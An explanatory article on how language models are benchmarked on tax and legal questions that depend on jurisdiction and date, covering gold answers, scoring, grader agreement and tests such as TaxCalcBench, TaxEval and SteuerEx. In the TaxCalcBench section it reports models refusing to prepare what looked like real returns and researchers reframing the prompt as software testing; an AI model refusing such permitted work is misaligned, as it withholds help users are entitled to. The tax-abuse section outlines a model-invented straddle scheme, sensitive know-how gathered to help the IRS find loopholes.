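# Testing language models on tax and legal questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction

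## What makes a tax or legal answer correct, and how models are tested on it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer tax and legal questions for a growing number of people who have no adviser to ask. The right answer to most of these questions depends on the jurisdiction (the country, state or locality whose rules apply) and on the version of the rule in force when the events happened. Researchers measure how often models get such answers right by building benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Errors already reach the courts. In *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the law professor Daniel Ho puts the number of legal cases involving hallucinated material, meaning statements about the law that the actual legal source does not support,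 at over 1,700.

### One question, several right answers

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three models how long a landlord may keep a deposit after the tenant moves out. Their paper, *Place Matters*, compares what chatbots know about the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. For Los Angeles the answer is 21 days, under California's Civil Code. In Washington State it is 30 days, under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.18.280*. A landlord who has held the deposit for 25 days is therefore late in California but still on time in Washington.

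Washington's deadline has also changed. Washington Realtors (2023), a trade association of estate agents, reports that the legislature raised it from 14 days to 21 in 2016 because a court of appeals had restricted landlords' use of estimated repair costs. The legislature revised the deposit rules again in 2023, and the limit is now 30 days. After 25 days, the landlord would therefore have been late in Washington too if the tenant had moved out in 2020. The correct answer usually depends on the fact date, which is the date of the events in the question, and the date when somebody asks a chatbot is often irrelevant.

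One section of a statute may tie different rules to different events, so finding the right fact date can take some care. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2801* (2024) requires landlords to photograph a flat at the start of any tenancy that begins on or after July 1, 2025, but the duty to photograph it at the end of a tenancy applies from April 1, 2025. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 12* (2023) generally caps deposits at one month's rent, but this cap does not apply to deposits that the landlord took before July 1, 2024. If a tenant moved in before July 1, 2024 and left in May 2025, the old cap applies to the deposit, but the landlord must still photograph the flat at the end of the tenancy.

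An answer also needs a legal source, and sources differ in weight. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. A regulation is a more detailed rule that a government body makes under powers from a statute. Case law consists of court decisions, which in countries such as the United States and Britain can bind later courts. Official guidance is an authority's explanation of the rules, like the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, and is generally not law itself. Washington's legislative staff include a similar warning in their summaries, such as the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1074 House Bill Report*, which states that the analysis is not part of the legislation. Guidance can also be slightly wrong. The San Francisco Rent Board's *Upcoming changes to Security Deposit laws* opens by giving April 1, 2025 as the start date for both sets of photographs, but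 the statute sets July 1 for those taken at the beginning of a tenancy. A chatbot that repeated the page's opening sentence would give a wrong date, even though its source was official.

Lawyers use pinpoint citations, which give the exact place of a rule inside a statute or judgment, so that a reader can check the rule quickly. For example, "Civ. Code § 1950.5(f)(1)" means section 1950.5 of the Civil Code, subdivision (f), paragraph (1). The California Senate Judiciary Committee puts citations like this after the rules it lists in its bill analysis.

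A fluent answer can give the rule for the wrong place or date, or cite the wrong source, without any sign of the error in its wording. For a tenant leaving a flat in Seattle today, a 21-day deadline for returning the deposit is wrong because it is California's rule, and 14 days is wrong because it is Washington's rule from before 2016. In an experiment by Curran and colleagues, a model correctly gave 21 days for Los Angeles but cited § 1950.5(g)(1), when the deadline is in (h)(1). The lawyers who checked the citation found something else there and marked the answer as a minor hallucination.

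That last verdict looks a little harsh. In the 2023 text, the deadline was at (g)(1). The 2024 act added photograph rules as a new subdivision (g) and moved the deadline to (h), so the model's citation was probably outdated, not invented. It may even have been correct when the model produced it, because the tests ran in late 2024, the governor had approved the act only that September, and most California acts take effect on the following January 1. Curran and colleagues do not discuss the amendment. The example is small, but it shows that test designers have to specify which version of the law they grade against, or they will count some correct answers as errors.

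### Where the gold answer comes from

The answer that a test treats as correct is its gold answer. Test builders have four main places to get one.

Tax software can supply the correct answer to questions that end in a number. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) built *TaxCalcBench* from 51 invented US tax returns in the test suite of their employer, Column Tax. The company makes a tax engine, a program that turns a person's financial data into a finished return. Human specialists wrote the cases, and the engine verified the results. But an engine is one company's translation of English instructions into code. Bock and colleagues point out that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, has no engine of its own and publishes no answer key, so there is no official result that would reveal a mistake in the software.

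Exam solutions come from professional graders. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 115 questions in German university tax exams held between 2016 and 2024. German tax law changes often, so a correct answer to a 2016 exam may now be wrong. Another risk is that a model was trained on exams that are publicly available. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) warns of this for older US bar exam questions, which are part of a public training set.

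A decision by a court or agency has the most authority of the four, but it settles only one set of facts under the law at the time, and a legislature may change that law soon afterwards, as Washington's did in 2016. Agencies can also overlook provisions. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) compared a research tool with a survey of state unemployment law that takes attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile. The tool's accuracy was 83%. When the researchers checked the disagreements, they found provisions that the attorneys had missed. Correcting these gaps in the gold answer removed roughly half of the tool's apparent mistakes and raised its accuracy to 92%.

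When a question has no settled answer, only expert opinion is left to judge responses by, and experts are fallible. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked sixteen US professors of contract law to answer typical student questions. Fellow professors who read the answers without knowing who wrote them flagged about 12% as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. For one professor, the share was close to 40%.

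### Ways of scoring

The simplest method is exact match, under which an answer must equal the gold answer to pass. Bock and colleagues count a return as correct only if every line they check is right to the dollar. In one of their cases, a head of household has a taxable income of 26,000 dollars. Claude Opus 4 took 10% of the first 16,550 and 12% of the remaining 9,450, for a total of 2,789 dollars. But the IRS instructions require people with incomes under 100,000 dollars to look up their tax in a printed table, which gives 2,792 for any head of household with an income between 26,000 and 26,050. The answer was three dollars too low, so the return failed. Bock and colleagues also report a lenient score that allows errors of up to five dollars a line, which raises the share of correct returns by 15 to 20 percentage points. That is a large difference for a scoring rule to make, but the strict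 score matches what the IRS expects.

Exact-match scores on yes/no questions can also overstate a system's ability, because guesses are often right. Answering yes every time would have been correct for half of the unemployment questions that Afane and colleagues used.

Answers can earn partial credit, as in exams. Wind and colleagues split each reference solution into separate legal statements and assign points to each, for a total of 1,035.5 across the benchmark. A grader checks whether the answer contains each statement and adds up the points. An answer that has the right provision but makes a small arithmetic error keeps most of its points.

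A rubric lists the points for which a grader gives or withholds credit, and the same rubric can serve many questions. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, uses ten criteria, including whether the result is correct, whether the answer spots every legal issue, and how well it ties each element of the rule to the facts. The scores are added to give a total out of 100, which is then converted to the German scale of 0 to 18, on which 4 is a pass. A rubric makes long written answers comparable, but graders must still judge how well an answer meets each criterion, and they differ on that.

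Preference scoring uses no gold answer. In the study by Salinas and colleagues, the professors saw two anonymous answers to the same question and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They made 2,918 of these comparisons. The method suits questions on which two opposing answers can both be good, but the preferred answer may still be wrong if the other was worse.

All of this is slow for people to do, so researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Salinas and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Nagl and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the twelve systems being tested. This could have biased the results, but the ranking stayed stable when they tried five other judges on part of the data. Salinas and colleagues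 chose a judge from a model family that was not being tested, and first checked its choices against those of the professors.

None of these scores measure how sure the model sounded, which requires separate measures such as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

### Agreement between graders

If grading involves judgement, a reader will want to know whether a second grader would have given the same marks. Raw agreement overstates this, because two people who marked at random would still coincide fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

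$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as follows.

| | B: correct | B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **A: incorrect** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

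The two graders both mark 60 of the 100 answers correct and both mark 20 incorrect, so they agree on 80 and $p_o$ is 0.80. Each grader marks 70% of the answers correct. By chance, both would mark an answer correct 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time and incorrect 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the graders' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

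Kappa depends heavily on how unevenly the marks are split between correct and incorrect. If the same two graders had agreed on 78 correct answers and only 2 incorrect ones, and again split 10 and 10 on the rest, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be about 0.79 and kappa only 0.05. By a common convention, values above 0.60 count as substantial agreement. The two lawyers in *Place Matters* reached 0.66 on the 201 answers they both labelled, and the model judge used by Nagl and colleagues reached 0.60 against human graders. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of graders, allows for missing marks, and can treat a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. A high value on either measure shows that graders are consistent, but they can still be wrong, as when two lawyers rely on the same superseded text.

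### Training cutoff and retrieval

A model's training data ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model has learned nothing about later changes in the law. Bock and colleagues tested only models with a cutoff in 2025, reasoning that earlier ones lack complete information about the 2024 tax year. Wind and colleagues compared models with cutoffs from March 2023 to January 2025, so some of them could not have been trained on the rules behind the latest exams. Even a model with a recent cutoff may apply an old rule, since text about that rule stays in the training data and may well be more plentiful than text about its replacement.

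The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of statutes, judgments or other legal documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. Zheng and colleagues explain that developers turned to retrieval because the law keeps changing while a model's knowledge stays fixed. The search can miss the governing statute, because a tenant's question often has few words in common with it. It can also return outdated law. The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *California Civil Code 1950.5* is an undated copy of the deposit statute that still has the cap at two months' rent for an unfurnished home. The copy is on the court's website and looks authoritative, but that cap is wrong for most deposits taken today.

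### From American collections to tests that change the place

The earliest legal benchmarks mostly tested whether models could classify texts. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is much broader, testing 20 models on 162 tasks from 36 data sources, with many of the tasks written by lawyers. They cover six kinds of legal reasoning, including spotting the issue, recalling the rule and applying it to facts. Guha and colleagues note that the relevant rule may differ between California and New York, and acknowledge in a footnote that the collection leans towards American law. A high LegalBench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle a question about a tenancy in England.

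Later tests each covered a single country. Nagl and colleagues list examples from China, Korea, Greece, Switzerland and Thailand, including a Thai test on financial and tax law. *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice, with tasks ranging from naming the topic of a text to computing the tax due. Such tests can show that an answer is wrong, but they seldom show whether the model applied another country's rule, an error known as jurisdiction confusion.

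Testing whether a model adjusts its answer to the jurisdiction requires asking the same question about different places. Hariri and Ho's *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) uses question templates with a blank for the jurisdiction, such as whether a claimant there can choose to have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefits. Zheng and colleagues assembled 6,853 yes/no questions on housing law from more than 50 US jurisdictions. Ho is an author of both papers and of LegalBench, and much of the American work comes from the same group at Stanford. Curran and colleagues compared cities in different countries by removing every trace of the original location from 100 Reddit requests for legal advice, then inserting Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Other tests change the date instead, giving a model the same question under a German statute before and after its amendment.

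## US federal tax: returns checked against tax software, and questions checked by people

Tests of US federal tax fix the jurisdiction and usually the year, so they mostly measure whether a model can apply the rules once it is clear which ones govern. Some compare a model's figures with the output of tax software, and others compare its written answers with those of tax professionals.

### The tax on 60,000 dollars of wages

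Take a single person who earned 60,000 dollars in wages in 2024 and had no other income. The standard deduction, a flat amount that most people subtract instead of listing their expenses, was 14,600 dollars, which leaves a taxable income of 45,400. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, give the rates for that year: 10% on the first 11,600 dollars and 12% on income between there and 47,150. So the formula gives

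$$0.10 \times 11{,}600 + 0.12 \times 33{,}800 = 1{,}160 + 4{,}056 = 5{,}216$$

The shortcut in Thomson Reuters' *2024 Form 1040 Quick Tax Method* (2024) is to take 12% of the whole 45,400 and subtract 232, which also gives 5,216. At this income, though, the tax on the return must come from the printed table. The IRS's *Tax and Earned Income Credit Tables* (2024) group incomes into bands, 50 dollars wide from 3,000 dollars upwards, and list the tax due at each band's midpoint. For incomes from 45,400 to 45,450, the midpoint is 45,425 and the tax is 5,219.

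The gap is only 3 dollars, but the tax is used to calculate the total owed and then the refund, so those lines are wrong too. Under strict scoring, the return fails just as it would if the model had omitted the deduction. An answer of 5,216 is still good enough for somebody who only wants to know roughly what they owe.

This return would pass under the lenient score, which allows a five-dollar margin, but some returns with the same mistake would fail. In the next bracket the rate is 22%, so the tax on half a band is 5.50 dollars instead of 3. For a single person with a taxable income of exactly 50,000 dollars, the formula gives 6,053 dollars and the table gives 6,059, so the return fails on both scores.

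### TaxCalcBench in 2025

TaxCalcBench tests only the calculation step of filing a tax return, not collecting documents or entering data. Bock and colleagues gave the models every input, complete and labelled, and a prompt that listed the lines of Form 1040, the main federal return, with short instructions. The 51 returns include wages, self-employment, capital gains, interest and dividends, but no state taxes. The prompt also said that the task was to help test software, because the models sometimes refused to prepare what looked like a real person's return.

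Four models took the test at five levels of thinking budget (how much text a model may produce while reasoning), with four runs of every return at each level. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right on the strict score and 52% on the lenient one. Its score for individual lines was 81%. At that rate, a return with ten checked lines would be entirely right only about 12% of the time if errors were independent. The actual share is higher because one early mistake spoils the lines that depend on it, and some returns are much easier than others.

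A larger thinking budget helped some models a lot. Claude Opus 4 got 8% of returns right at the lowest setting and 27% at its best setting. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got its best strict score at the lowest setting. None of the models was consistent, and the share of returns that a model got right in every run fell as Bock and colleagues counted more runs. Rivet, a tax company with its own benchmark, points out that clients do not offer five chances to get an answer right.

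Besides the tax table, Bock and colleagues found that models struggled with supporting forms and with eligibility for credits, such as those for children and low earners. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted a 1,212-dollar penalty for withdrawing savings early from 1,222 dollars of interest and reported the remaining 10 dollars as the interest. The penalty is deductible, but on a different form. Deducting it once in either place lowers the taxpayer's adjusted gross income by the same amount, so the error is mainly in where the penalty was deducted. The same run reported the taxable part of a pension benefit as 1,690 dollars instead of 1,689.

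In another error, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong federal poverty line to calculate the premium tax credit, which subsidises health insurance. The calculation compares the taxpayer's income with that line, and the model used 15,060 dollars where the gold answer has 14,580. Bock and colleagues record only a wrong figure, but 15,060 dollars is the official poverty line for 2024, and the credit for 2024 uses the previous year's line. A model can therefore choose the wrong version of a rule even when the test fixes the tax year.

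### The same test with newer models

Those scores are now out of date. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) has the newest results. It ran current models on TaxCalcBench returns for tax year 2025, with and without web search.

| Model | Tax year | Web search | Returns right (strict) | Returns right (lenient) | Lines right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2024 | no | 27% | 43% | 78% |
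| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2024 | no | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | no | 38% | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | no | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2025 | yes | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-6 | 2025 | yes | 66% | 78% | 89% |

Without search, models seem to have improved very little in more than a year, but the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of returns fall under different law. In the middle of 2025, Congress changed several rules for that year, including raising the cap on deducting state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000. A model that relies on memory can easily fill a 2025 return with figures from 2024. The large gain from searching would fit that kind of error, although search could also have led the models to the tax table. Search helped Claude Fable 5.1 much less, raising its score only from 40% to 48%.

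Han and colleagues also had models write a program from the official forms and instructions, then ran the program on the returns instead of asking the model to fill in each one. GPT-6's program got all 51 of the 2024 returns right at the first attempt. On the 2025 returns, its first program scored 95%, and a version that the model repaired using a separate set of example returns scored 100%. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got 6% of returns right by filling them in and 62.5% with its first program. The models evidently understand the instructions far better than the returns they fill in suggest, but are bad at carrying out a long chain of dependent steps without a mistake.

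The scores for the programs and for models working directly may not cover the same returns. For tax year 2025, the models' percentages fit a set of 50 returns and the programs' percentages fit a set of 40, although Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51. They also report that the 51 returns for 2024 exercise 98.6% of the cells on the forms but only 73.1% of the branches, the alternative paths a calculation can take. A program could therefore score 100% and still be wrong for a taxpayer whose situation involves a branch the returns don't test.

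### How far to trust the software

Column Tax sells tax engines, and its employees conclude in their paper that such engines are still needed. Readers can check the scores without trusting the company, because it published the code and data. The Mississippi Department of Revenue also includes the company's engine on its list of approved software for individual returns in the 2026 filing season. The commercial conclusion has held up less well than the test, because a model can now write an engine that passes the test.

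The lack of an official answer key, which software engineers call the oracle problem, is a harder problem. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues cite real failures of tax software. The free program OpenTaxSolver misapplied the eligibility rules for the low earners' credit, and the commercial program TaxSlayer blocked eligible people from claiming health insurance credits. Han and colleagues took the example returns they used for repairs from OpenTaxSolver.

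Other answer keys have had mistakes too. When Han and colleagues compared 50 cells of a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with their reference version, seven differed. The model was wrong in six, but in the seventh the reference gave widowed taxpayers 400,000 dollars where the instructions have 200,000. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) took its answers for US returns from TAXSIM, a calculator that economists use. The researchers had to resolve three discrepancies that appeared only when they compared TAXSIM with machine-written rules across several tax years. The IRS itself published a *Correction to the tax rate schedules in the 2024 Instructions* because a base amount was 1,000 dollars too high for married people who file separately and have high incomes.

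One way to test tax software without an answer key is to compare related taxpayers. A blind person gets a larger deduction, so they should never owe more than an otherwise identical sighted person. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues point out that such simple checks miss systematic errors. A program that applied a flat 12% rate to 20,000 dollars would calculate a tax of 2,400 dollars instead of 2,168, but would still pass a check that people with higher incomes pay more tax. To catch such errors, they compare how fast the tax rises between several incomes, which exposes the flat rate.

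### When the taxpayer has left something out

TaxCalcBench gives the model a complete set of facts, which real taxpayers seldom do. DAPLab's *TaxBench*, a Columbia University project, was meant to test whether a model asks for missing facts and applies overlapping rules in the right order of precedence. It was still unfinished in July 2026, but the group has since completed it as *TaxLab*. The paper is still under review, and the data are not yet public.

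TaxLab has 55 invented taxpayers for tax year 2025. Their reference returns come from 3,142 small rules, each of which fills one field on a form and cites an official source. A certified accountant checked every rule and every return. A reader who doubts a figure can trace it to the provision behind it, which makes the answer key easier to audit than commercial tax software.

The model gets an empty workbook, a collection of IRS guidance and some of the facts. A simulated taxpayer holds the remaining facts and answers only the exact question asked. For example, the model learns about medical bills only if it asks about them. None of the three published scores counts the model's questions, so a failure to ask shows up only as a wrong field.

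Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the strictest score, getting every key field right in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 got the right final result on Form 1040 in 81.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated in a few places, and its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

### TaxEval and the missing fifth

Many tax questions don't involve filling in a form. *TaxEval*, from Vals AI, a company that runs private benchmarks, has more than 1,500 questions that tax experts wrote and double-checked, and 1,223 of them make up the secret test set. About a sixth are numerical. The others ask the model to interpret a provision, compare two treatments or describe a recent change. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each written answer with the experts' answer and scores the reasoning separately. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on model training that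 uses TaxEval as one of its tests, describes running the judge once for each score, with no second run to catch errors.

By September 1, 2026, Vals AI had archived the test because performance had "saturated", though the top score, by Muse Spark 1.2, was only 80.38%. The test was saturated in the sense that it no longer separated good models from mediocre ones. GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.53%, GPT 5.5 scored 74.98%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 75.96%. With 1,223 questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two.

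Even the best model gets a fifth of the questions wrong. Vals AI says that the hardest questions need long calculations, a judgement about which laws and numbers to use, or more recent data. That is surely true of some of them, but if difficulty were the whole explanation, much stronger models should have scored clearly higher than GPT-4o, and most did not. Some answers were probably marked wrong because of errors in the answer key or the judge's grading. Nearly 16% of the questions concern updates and current affairs, where a gold answer can easily go out of date.

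The sample question that Vals AI publishes supports this suspicion. A married man filing jointly has an income of 300,000 dollars in 2023 before investments. He also receives 20,000 dollars of interest on corporate bonds and 15,000 on tax-free municipal bonds, and makes a profit of 40,000 dollars on an artwork he has owned for five years. The question asks for the tax on the investments. The gold answer is 18,280 dollars, which is what results from the following sum:

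- 28% of the 40,000-dollar gain on the artwork: 11,200
- 24% of the 20,000 dollars of taxable interest: 4,800
- the 3.8% net investment income tax on both together: 2,280

The first item is wrong. The 28% rate for collectibles is a maximum, and a gain that falls in a lower bracket is taxed at that bracket's rate. The couple's whole income is $360,000 before deductions, which is below the $364,200 top of the 24% bracket for joint returns in 2023. The tax on the artwork is therefore $9,600 and the total is $16,680. A model that gave this correct total would have been marked wrong. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors are, but Vals AI chose this one to illustrate a correct answer, and at least two experts should have seen it.

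The company's newer test, Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, moves to corporate tax research with web search and other tools. Each of its 193 test questions has a rubric with an average of 23.6 checks, and about 40% of the checks are compulsory, so that missing one reduces the score for the question to zero. Citations count as well:

$$\text{task score} = \text{rubric score} \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{citation quality})$$

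Citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real, authoritative documents. An answer whose citations are all invented can still earn up to 70% of the marks, which seems generous for legal research. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64%, but only 49.22% of its answers pass every check. This test does separate the models, with scores for finding the governing rule ranging from 44% for GPT 5.5 to 81% for GLM 5.3.

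The rubrics can require information that the question does not ask for. One public question asks whether New York and California refund a certain business tax credit when it exceeds the partner's own state income tax. New York does, while California only lets the partner carry the excess forward for up to five years. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero, and eleven of those twelve failed the same compulsory check, on how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. The question does not mention such a partner, so an answer that scored zero may well have told the user what they wanted to know.

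### Strategies that no software can check

Software can compute the tax on a transaction, but it cannot tell whether a court would accept a scheme for avoiding it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested models on this kind of judgement in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, to help the IRS find loopholes. They reconstructed 36 known strategies, mostly from the agency's public list of abusive transactions. Each strategy took a tax expert at least nine hours to reconstruct, because the details are deliberately left out of the public sources.

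In one strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts it into a trust, and later steps give an American taxpayer control over part of the trust. The American can then claim the $80 loss, though the foreigner keeps property rights worth as much as the asset. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether each strategy was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable strategy has a reasonable basis in some legal authority, which may be enough to avoid penalties. A correct strategy must meet the much higher standard of working under the law.

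For every strategy, Blair-Stanek and colleagues also wrote a sabotaged step that makes it fail. In the trust example, this step gives control to the foreigner instead of the American. An expert would call none of the 36 sabotaged strategies viable, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 as viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, accepted 31. The three newer models called none of the sabotaged strategies correct, but that means little because the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged steps until they got this result. With earlier drafts, the models had made unwarranted assumptions about the facts that would let the strategies work.

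When a strategy was missing one step, the best model supplied the right step in slightly over half of 144 cases. The models did worse at inventing a whole strategy from the legal texts, the starting facts and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of 36 attempts by o1-preview would work, and 7 of 36 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would do.

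One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which pools investments and passes gains and losses on to its participants, with a straddle, which is a pair of bets where one side gains what the other loses. Suppose each side moves by 100 dollars and the taxpayer holds 90% of the fund. The fund sells the losing side first, and the taxpayer receives 90 dollars of loss. The other participants then pay in enough money to shrink the taxpayer's share to 10%. When the fund sells the winning side later that year, the taxpayer receives only 10 dollars of gain. Congress has restricted straddles, but selling both sides within one tax year avoids those restrictions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no precedent. Their expert gave an opinion on whether the scheme would survive an IRS challenge, but no court has ruled on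 it.

The grading results for these answers are also relevant to TaxEval. When a model judge could compare an answer with the known missing step, its marks closely matched an expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). When the judges had to assess whole invented strategies, where a good answer could differ completely from the known one, the correlation fell to 0.48 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude gave half of the strategies higher marks than the expert did, and never gave the lowest mark.

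## Tax tests built from German exams, Korean rulings, Chinese practice and Indian law

Researchers who test models on tax law outside the United States have taken their reference answers from marked university exams in Germany, court rulings in South Korea, official texts and casebooks in China, and accountants in India. A model's score depends heavily on which kind of answer it must match, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model knows little about that country's tax law.

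### Marking a German exam statement by statement

SteuerEx, a German tax benchmark by Wind and colleagues, has 115 questions, each worth between 1 and 67 points, from 18 exams at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU). The researchers left out exams that relied on tables, calendars or diagrams. The solutions contain 752 separately marked statements. GPT-4o grades one statement at a time and receives the question, the whole solution, the model's answer and the points available.

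A two-point question asks what happens for tax purposes when a partnership opts to pay tax as a corporation under section 1a of the Corporate Income Tax Act. Wind and colleagues show how GPT-4o marked one model's answer:

| Statement in the solution | What the model wrote | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The option counts as a change of legal form (section 1a(2) of the act) | The switch is treated like a change of legal form, with the same citation | 1 of 1 |
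| Sections 20 to 23 of the Reorganisation Tax Act apply (section 25 of that act) | The company carries on with the existing book values of its assets, citing section 25 | 0.5 of 1 |

The answer earned 1.5 of 2 points, or 75%. An all-or-nothing score would have given it zero.

The half point is debatable. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the answer mentions the change of legal form but not sections 20 to 23. But the first statement had already earned a point for the change of legal form. The citation of section 25 would have been a better reason, because that section refers the reader to the sections the solution requires.

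The corporate tax exams in SteuerEx date from 2018 to 2023. German partnerships have been able to opt to be taxed as corporations only since 2022, so the oldest solutions cannot cover that option.

The points are spread very unevenly. Basic tax law and corporate tax account for 100 of the 115 questions, but the other 15, on tax procedure, income tax, partnerships and value-added tax, are worth 505 of the 1,035.5 points. One tax procedure question, from winter 2016/17, is worth 67 points, or 6.5% of the total. The tax procedure score is based on only three questions, too few to show how well a model knows the subject.

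### Scores of the models and the students

Wind and colleagues tested 17 models, including three versions of SteuerLLM, which they trained on German tax law. The models answered without access to statutes or search. The table shows the share of all points that some of these models earned and their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of points |
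|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 44.2% |
| SteuerLLM | 28 | 32.9% |
| Open-SteuerLLM | 28 | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | not disclosed | 26.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 70 | 23.7% |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 20.7% |
| Small-SteuerLLM | 10 | 20.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 | 6.1% |

These are the points the models actually earned. The paper's headline figures are lower, 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 28% for SteuerLLM, because they are averages over simulated exams. Wind and colleagues built each one by drawing questions at random until the points added up to exactly 1,035.5. Only questions worth few points still fit towards the end of each draw, so the simulated exams contain too many of them. The method was meant to show the margin of error, and the actual scores are the better guide to how the models did.

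Students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the area. SteuerLLM came closest in basic tax law, with 49% against the students' 57%, and trailed by the most, about 41 points, in both tax procedure and income tax. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% in basic tax law, above the students' average, although Wind and colleagues write that students outscored every model on average in all six areas. The 62% comes from the simulated exams, which understated SteuerLLM's score in the same area by eight points.

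The comparison with students is rough. German law students can usually take the statutes into an exam, while the models had to recall every section number. Human examiners marked the students, and GPT-4o marked the models.

### Does specialised training matter more than size?

Wind and colleagues built SteuerLLM by inserting eight new layers into Mistral Small, a general model. They trained mainly these layers and left the original ones unchanged so that the model would keep its general abilities. The training material included statutes, court decisions, legal commentaries and web pages about tax.

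It also included 485,092 artificial questions and answers. The researchers started from about 1,800 real exam questions. For each one, a program searched the web for German tax sources, and a language model used them to write an answer and then three new questions, which went through the same steps. The researchers discarded answers if the model had reported too little material or the search had found fewer than three sources.

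They conclude that specialised data and changes to a model's architecture are "more decisive than parameter scale". The best evidence for specialised training is the comparison between SteuerLLM, which scored 32.9%, and the model it was built from, Mistral Small, which scored 22.7%. Small-SteuerLLM gained about five points over its own starting model, Ministral 8B. Both specialised models are slightly larger than the originals, but SteuerLLM's four billion extra parameters would hardly explain a ten-point difference.

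The claim about size is much weaker. Within a family of models, the larger ones did far better: Gemma 3 went from 12.6% at 4 billion parameters to 26.4% at 27 billion, which is a bigger gain than SteuerLLM got from its training. Only four of the general models are known to be larger than SteuerLLM. It beat three of them, and the largest, DeepSeek-R1, beat it by 11 points without any special training in tax. (DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before it answers, so its lead may not come from size alone.)

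Two of the three larger models that lost belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The third, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, may have lost partly because of a limit on answer length. Wind and colleagues capped every answer, including the model's reasoning, at 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words. They raised the cap to 32,768 for DeepSeek-R1 because it sometimes reached the limit before writing an answer. They describe no such change for the 70-billion-parameter model, which also reasons before answering.

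The choice of models for comparison matters even more. The only proprietary one was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from July 2024. The comparison included no full-size model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although the evaluations continued until January 2026. By May 2026, Nagl and colleagues were testing closed flagship models on German law with 596 exam-style cases. SteuerEx supports only the narrower conclusion that in early 2025 specialised training let a mid-sized open model beat general open models up to two and a half times its size. Such a model could still be useful to a tax adviser who has to keep clients' data on the firm's own computers.

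SteuerLLM also had an advantage over general models because the 1,800 questions behind its training data came from the same university as the test. It had learned the topics and style of the exams on which the researchers graded it. They removed artificial questions that duplicated the originals, but this doesn't catch a reworded question about the same point of law. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that results from one university may not carry over to others. A fairer test would use exams from another university, such as Munich or Cologne.

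Open-SteuerLLM, the version trained without the private part of the training data, scored three points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit evidently came from material that other researchers can also use.

### Can GPT-4o mark tax exams?

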